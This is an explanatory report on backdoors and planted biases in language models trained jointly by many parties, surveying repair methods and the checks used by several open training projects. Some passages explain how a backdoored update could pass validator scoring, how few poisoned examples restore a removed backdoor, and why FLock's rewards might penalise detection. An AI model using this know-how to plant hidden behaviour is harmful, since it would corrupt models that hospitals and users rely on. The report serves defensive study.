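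The repair worked even when the researchers used harmless endings such as "thank you" in place of a suspected trigger. Their adapters had a rank of only 8, and one direction in the matrix B was usually stronger than the rest, so almost any added text changed the output mainly along that direction. The method in effect removes the adapter's strongest direction, which in these adapters carried the backdoor.

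After many rounds of averaging, the strongest direction in a jointly trained adapter could represent the medical skill that all the hospitals were teaching it. The repair would then remove the skill and leave the backdoor. Fu and Gao's theory also predicts failure when several directions are about equally strong, and the repair reached its limits with one of the models they tested, Spark-X2.6-4B.

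*LoRA-Patch* (2026) uses the base model as a reference instead, which suits participants who all hold a copy. It compares the model's internal direction associated with refusing before and after adding the adapter. In Llama-3.1-8B, all five backdoored adapters tested shifted this direction much more than a clean adapter did. The test included only one clean adapter, though, and an honest hospital's training might also shift the direction.

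Antipov also describes a method used during training. The developers add several specialised blocks to the model and steer any malicious behaviour into one of them, which they can later switch off. In most tests this cut the attack success rate from 100% to between 0 and 10%. The method would not help a hospital whose model was already affected, and a malicious participant who controlled its own training could decline to use the blocks.

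### How easily the backdoor returns

A backdoor can remain after a repair brings its attack success rate (ASR) down to zero. Fu and Gao trained repaired adapters again on just five poisoned examples. After one pass through them, the ASR returned to 92–100% for most of the repairs they tested, including Li and Kim's method and *LoRA-Patch*. A clean base model given the same five examples still had an ASR of zero at that point.

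The repaired adapters had a head start in relearning the backdoor. Their average loss on the poisoned examples during the first pass was 0.399, compared with 2.270 for a new adapter, or typical probabilities of about 67% and 10% for each token of the malicious answer. One reason is that editing B leaves A unchanged, so A still detects the trigger and a few examples are enough to reconnect the trigger to the response. This cannot be the only reason, because the backdoor also returned after Li and Kim's method, which edits both sides of the adapter's weight change. Fu and Gao found that a single round of that method left about 55% of the relevant signal in place.

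After a second pass, the clean base model also reached an ASR of 100%. A repair that only removes things can't be expected to do better than a clean model, so a backdoor's return after two passes is weak evidence about the quality of the repair. An adapter with ordinary, harmless training reached an ASR of only 42% after two passes. Fu and Gao therefore designed a repair that removes more of the suspicious directions and replaces them with directions from a harmless adapter. In a test on 50 prompts with three random seeds, this repair kept the ASR at about 1% after one pass and 43% after two. In a smaller test with a weaker reference adapter, the ASR after two passes was 67%.

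A hospital could supply such a reference by training an adapter on its own data alone, if those data contain no poison. Whether the extra protection is worthwhile depends on what the hospital does next. If it has left the project and trains only on clean data, suppressing the backdoor may be enough. If it rejoins the joint training while the malicious participant is still there, it will receive the backdoor again in the next round, and a repaired model may relearn it faster than one that never had it.

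## How exposed are the systems that people run today?

The attacks described so far took place in experiments, mostly with 4 to 16 participants that one research team controlled. Even the hospital project of Li, Chen and colleagues was a simulation. But a few public projects train language models with strangers over the internet. Their exposure depends on what they accept from outsiders, which can be changes to the weights, computing work on a few layers, or written answers. It also depends on which stage of training is open to outsiders, because organisers who open pretraining to everyone may still do the fine-tuning themselves.

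### Two models that strangers helped to pretrain

Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. Anyone with eight suitable Nvidia processors could join the training without approval and earn rewards through a blockchain, a shared public ledger (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Each round combined updates from at most 20 participants, with an average of 16.9, and at least 70 contributed over the whole run. The organisers then fine-tuned the model on their own, so outsiders influenced only the pretraining.

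A validator program called Gauntlet decides whose updates count. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, introduced it for a smaller model. For an update Δ and a sample of text D, the validator calculates

score(Δ, D) = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D),

where L is the loss, θ the current weights and β a small step size. (The update enters with a minus sign because these papers define it as the old weights minus the new ones.) A positive score means that the update helps the model predict the sample.

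The validator calculates this score twice, once on text it assigned to that participant and once on randomly chosen text. An honest participant has just trained on its assigned text, so its update should help more on that text. A participant that copied someone else's update would have no such advantage, and its ranking would fall over time. The validator also checks that updates arrive on time, have the right format and come from an up-to-date copy of the model. Covenant scales updates relative to their median size, so a participant cannot gain ten times the influence by making its update ten times larger.

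These checks reward useful work, but a backdoored update can also be useful. If an update consists of a useful part and a hidden part, then for a small step

score ≈ β·(∇L·Δ_useful) + β·(∇L·Δ_hidden),

where ∇L records how the loss on the sample responds to each weight. The second term is close to zero unless the sample contains the trigger. A participant that did its assigned work and added a backdoor would therefore score about as well as an honest one. This is an argument from the formula, not a test result, but in the 2025 paper Lidin and colleagues themselves list malicious behaviour that the scoring misses as a remaining risk.

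A Covenant participant processed 5,760 passages in each round. The 250 poisoned documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments would make up only about 4% of those passages. However, those experiments had a single trainer. In Covenant, the backdoor would also have to survive averaging with some 16 other updates, thousands of further rounds and the organisers' fine-tuning, and nobody has shown that it would.

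Pluralis-8B (July 2026) is smaller, with 8.6 billion weights, but more people could take part because most contributors used consumer graphics cards. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, report that 330 contributor machines joined over 40 days. The project divided the model's layers into seven stages. Contributors could hold only the middle five, while the company Pluralis ran the first and the last. Several machines held copies of each stage. The copies' weights were regularly averaged, and only Pluralis's own machines calculated the averages.

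Before admitting a machine, the project can check four things:

- it has enough memory and a fast enough connection;
- it runs an unmodified copy of the project's software;
- the other machines can reach it;
- its owner has an authenticated identity, which the project can later bar.

The software check matters most for hidden behaviour. In the pipeline attack that Ersoy and colleagues demonstrated, the attacker altered the weights of its own stage, which unmodified software would not do. But verifying what software runs on a stranger's computer is hard, and a determined attacker might defeat the check.

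Such an attacker would also lack a complete copy of the model. Ersoy and colleagues' attacker prepared its backdoor on a private copy, which it could do because the model was public. Contributors to Pluralis-8B never receive the whole model, and even if they cooperated across all five middle stages, they would lack the first and last. A group that fine-tuned a public model in slices would not have this protection, because anyone could download the starting weights. The verifiers that Dolatabadi and colleagues designed for this kind of training check for sabotage that disrupts it, so they would not replace the missing protection.

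### Two projects that accept answers

In INTELLECT-2 (2025), Jaghouar and colleagues fine-tuned QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion weights, using reinforcement learning to improve its mathematics and programming. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, but outsiders only generated answers. Trusted machines made every change to the weights, so nobody could submit a poisoned adapter.

The main check verifies that an answer came from the right model. While generating an answer, a contributor's machine records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal signals every 32 tokens. A trusted validator later runs the answer through its own copy of the model and compares the fingerprints. Validation can be up to 100 times faster than generating the answer.

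Validators can save more time by checking only a random sample. If they check a share c of the files, the chance that n bad files all escape is

(1 − c)ⁿ.

If one file in ten is checked, the chance of missing every one of 20 bad files would be only 12%. A contributor caught once pays a financial penalty and loses its place, which discourages repeated cheating.

A matching fingerprint shows that the right model processed the text, but the text could have come from another source. A second check therefore tests whether the model is likely to have generated the tokens. This check resembles the token check that Blagoev and colleagues tested on shared answers, so it would probably also miss false sums and overlong answers.

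Against overlong answers, INTELLECT-2 has a further protection that its designers added for another reason. They wanted users to be able to set how long the model thinks, so they defined the reward as

reward = task reward − α·|target length − actual length|,

with α set to 0.0003. An answer that runs 4,000 tokens over its target loses 1.2 points, more than the single point for being correct. In principle, this removes the incentive that the length attack exploits.

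Gensyn's network is much more open. *Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) describes a public demonstration in which thousands of volunteers trained small models on their own computers. Each volunteer's machine shared questions, reference answers and its model's attempts as plain text. The other machines chose which attempts to train on and scored them locally. The design also allows people to contribute answers that no model wrote.

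In the demonstration, machines picked answers at random with no filter, which leaves them open in principle to all four of Blagoev and colleagues' attacks. The token check would help little because the volunteers ran different models, but a judge model could still screen the answers.

Habits can spread quickly in such a network. In a controlled experiment with eight small models, Amico and colleagues dropped a special reward for correct formatting because the format spread "almost immediately" without it. However, the format helped answers earn the ordinary reward because the scoring program had to be able to read them. A phrase that doesn't help earn reward might spread more slowly.

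A cautious volunteer could train only on their own model's answers, but would lose most of the benefit of joining. In the same experiment, the models' total reward was 562 without sharing and 1,093 when half of their training answers came from others. With three quarters from others, the total fell to 946 and performance fluctuated sharply. Amico and colleagues suggest better filtering for large networks in which participants cannot trust one another.

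### Does FLock resist backdoors?

FLock is the only one of these systems whose designers report a successful test against a backdoor. In *Scaling Decentralized Learning with FLock* (2025), Cheng, Sun and colleagues describe joint fine-tuning in which participants and validators deposit tokens that they can lose for bad work. Validators score each submission, and the system weights their scores by deposit:

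rᵢ = Σⱼ sⱼ·rⱼᵢ / Σⱼ sⱼ,

where rⱼᵢ is validator j's score for submission i and sⱼ is its deposit.

The test used Qwen2.5 72B, a 2024 model, and eight simulated government agencies, one of them malicious. Without a defence, the attack success rate approached 90% within 40 rounds under three standard ways of combining updates. With FLock, it stayed near zero for all 200 rounds, and the model's score on a general knowledge test rose from about 85.8% to over 86.6%.

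This result is hard to interpret because the paper does not describe the trigger or the validators' questions. Cheng and colleagues designed the backdoor to leave general performance intact, so a validator who asked ordinary questions should have seen nothing wrong. Perhaps the validators' questions happened to include the trigger, or perhaps the malicious updates were worse in some other way. In the first case, the result would not carry over to a real project, whose validators would not know the trigger. The test also did not compare the method with any existing defence, such as Krum or FreqFed.

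The payment rule might even discourage detection, because validators earn more when their scores are close to the consensus. Suppose a validator with a tenth of the deposits discovers the trigger and scores a submission 0, while all the others score it 0.9. The consensus is 0.81, so that validator's score differs from it by 0.81 and the others' scores by only 0.09. The validator that found the backdoor would lose most of its reward for that submission.

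The paper's most prominent security result concerns prompts optimised to trick a model into answering harmful requests, not backdoors. The success rate of these prompts fell by more than 68%, from 38.3% to 12.1%.

### Proof of honest work is not proof of a harmless result

Recomputation gives a much stronger guarantee than scoring. In *Verde* (2025), Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues describe a client who gives the same training job to two or more providers. The client accepts the results if they match, and otherwise a referee can find out who is wrong without repeating the whole job.

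Each provider keeps fingerprints of the model at regular points in training. The referee finds the first interval in which the fingerprints diverge, and the providers repeat that interval with more frequent records. With 20 records at each level, the dispute in an 8,000-step run narrows to 400 steps, then 20, then one. The referee then searches within that step in the same way to find the single operation in dispute, such as one matrix multiplication, and calculates it itself. The client gets the correct result as long as one provider is honest.

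This works only if honest providers obtain exactly the same numbers. Different processors add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding, so Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order. The software slowed a Llama model with 1 billion weights by about 60%, so two providers would together need roughly 3.2 times the computing of a single ordinary run. That is still much less than a cryptographic proof of the same work, which would need at least 10,000 times the computing of the work itself.

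Verde verifies that the providers followed the client's instructions, including its choice of data. If the data contain poisoned examples, every honest provider will produce the same backdoored model, so the results will match. Hospital projects face a further problem, because a second provider could repeat a hospital's training only if it received the private notes the project is meant to protect.

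The table assesses each system's checks against the attacks described earlier. The entries are inferences from the systems' designs, because only FLock's check has a reported backdoor test.

| Check | Would probably stop | Would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant: usefulness and size of updates | Enlarged updates | A backdoor in an update that also does useful work |
| Agora: unmodified software | Altered weights in one stage | The same alteration, if someone defeats the software check |
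| INTELLECT-2: fingerprints and token choices | Inserted phrases, unusual code libraries | False statements that the model already finds fairly likely |
| Gensyn's demonstration: random choice of answers | None of the attacks on shared answers | All of them |
| FLock: validators' scores | Updates that lower ordinary performance | A backdoor whose trigger the validators never use |
| Verde: recomputation | Altered slices, dishonest averaging | Poisoned examples in the agreed data |

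None of these checks would reliably detect a planted bias. A model that recommended one drug slightly too often would predict ordinary text almost as well as before, and a provider could follow every instruction while training on slanted data.

### Is the danger overstated?

In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, two of them at Google, argue that research on poisoning assumes unrealistically powerful attackers. Google was already using federated learning in its phone keyboard, Apple in Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank in credit-risk models. Many published attacks assumed that a quarter of the participants were malicious, which would mean 250 million phones for a keyboard with a billion installations.

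Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it realistic for attackers to compromise at most 0.1% of participants if they poison data, and at most 0.01% if they manipulate updates, which requires breaking into the device. At their estimate of $25 per phone, buying 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, and buying 25% would cost $6.25 billion.

They tested these shares of malicious participants on small classifiers. With plain averaging, poisoned data lowered accuracy on handwriting recognition from 83.4% to 81.4%, and manipulated updates lowered it to 73.4%. Defences that need little computation, such as a cap on update size, mostly kept losses below one percentage point even when 1% of participants were malicious. In groups of up to 100 organisations, poisoned data had no effect even with plain averaging. They thought manipulated updates were unlikely in such groups, because banks and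 hospitals sign contracts and maintain their software professionally.

This is a good argument about phones, but it applies poorly to hidden behaviour in language models. Shejwalkar and colleagues studied attacks that reduce accuracy, whereas a backdoor is meant to leave accuracy unchanged. In the 2018 experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, eight manipulated participants out of 80,000 (0.01%) were enough to reach 50% accuracy on the backdoor task. Nobody filtered the updates in that experiment, so capping their size might have prevented the backdoor.

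The realistic shares of attackers also don't apply to small groups. One malicious hospital among 16 is 6% of the group, and one Covenant participant supplied about 6% of an average round. A single attacker would make up 0.1% or less only in a group of at least 1,000. The 2025 and 2026 experiments with 4 to 16 participants are therefore poor models of a phone keyboard, but reasonable models of a hospital consortium and even of an open project that combines 20 updates at a time.

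Those experiments partly support the sceptics. In Zhao, Hu and Liu's tests, poisoned data had almost no effect when one of ten participants held it, but it planted a working backdoor when four did. Contracts and well-maintained software would not stop four hospitals from downloading the same poisoned dataset. Biswas and colleagues showed that a single attacker was enough in a system with 16 participants and no server.

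Exposure varies widely. Large phone networks with a cap on updates seem fairly safe from a few rogue devices. A consortium of known organisations is more at risk from shared public data or an intruder than from a partner that joined to cheat. An open network that trains on unfiltered answers from strangers is the most exposed, although the models in Gensyn's demonstration were small, which limits the harm they could do.

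None of the works discussed here documents a malicious participant planting a backdoor or a bias in a publicly run joint training project. This is only mildly reassuring, because most of the checks in these projects target people who want payment without doing the work. A planted behaviour could pass those checks and go unnoticed until someone used the trigger.

### Legal duties and responsibility

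Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning attacks, which manipulate training data or the pre-trained components used in training. The article does not prescribe a method or a maximum attack success rate.

It also refers to attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system. A malicious participant in joint training has permission to alter the model, so this phrase may not cover them. The separate wording on poisoning has no such limit and probably applies to any attacker.

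Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, the rules for most high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A project should check which date now applies to its kind of system.

General-purpose models have separate duties, and the strictest, which include adversarial testing, apply to models that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk above 10²⁵ training operations. A common estimate is six operations per weight and token, which for Covenant-72B gives

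6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³,

about a twentieth of the threshold. Openness to strangers does not in itself trigger the stricter duties.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a revised taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in March 2025. The taxonomy distinguishes poisoned data from poisoned models and covers malicious updates sent by participants in federated learning. It gives organisations a common vocabulary and a list of possible defences, but following it is voluntary.

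Under the AI Act, the main responsibility falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system or has it developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under their own name. If a hospital consortium releases one model through a server, the provider is probably the organisation that runs the project. Without a server, each hospital ends up with a different model. Because putting a system into service for one's own use also counts, each hospital could be the provider of its own version and responsible for any backdoor that version picked up from another hospital.

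Recovering the costs from the culprit requires knowing who it was. Agora authenticates every contributor, but Covenant's report counts contributors only by their blockchain identities, which can change owners. A consortium can do better by agreeing in writing who keeps records of the updates, who may inspect them and who pays if the model causes harm, although keeping those records would rule out secure aggregation.
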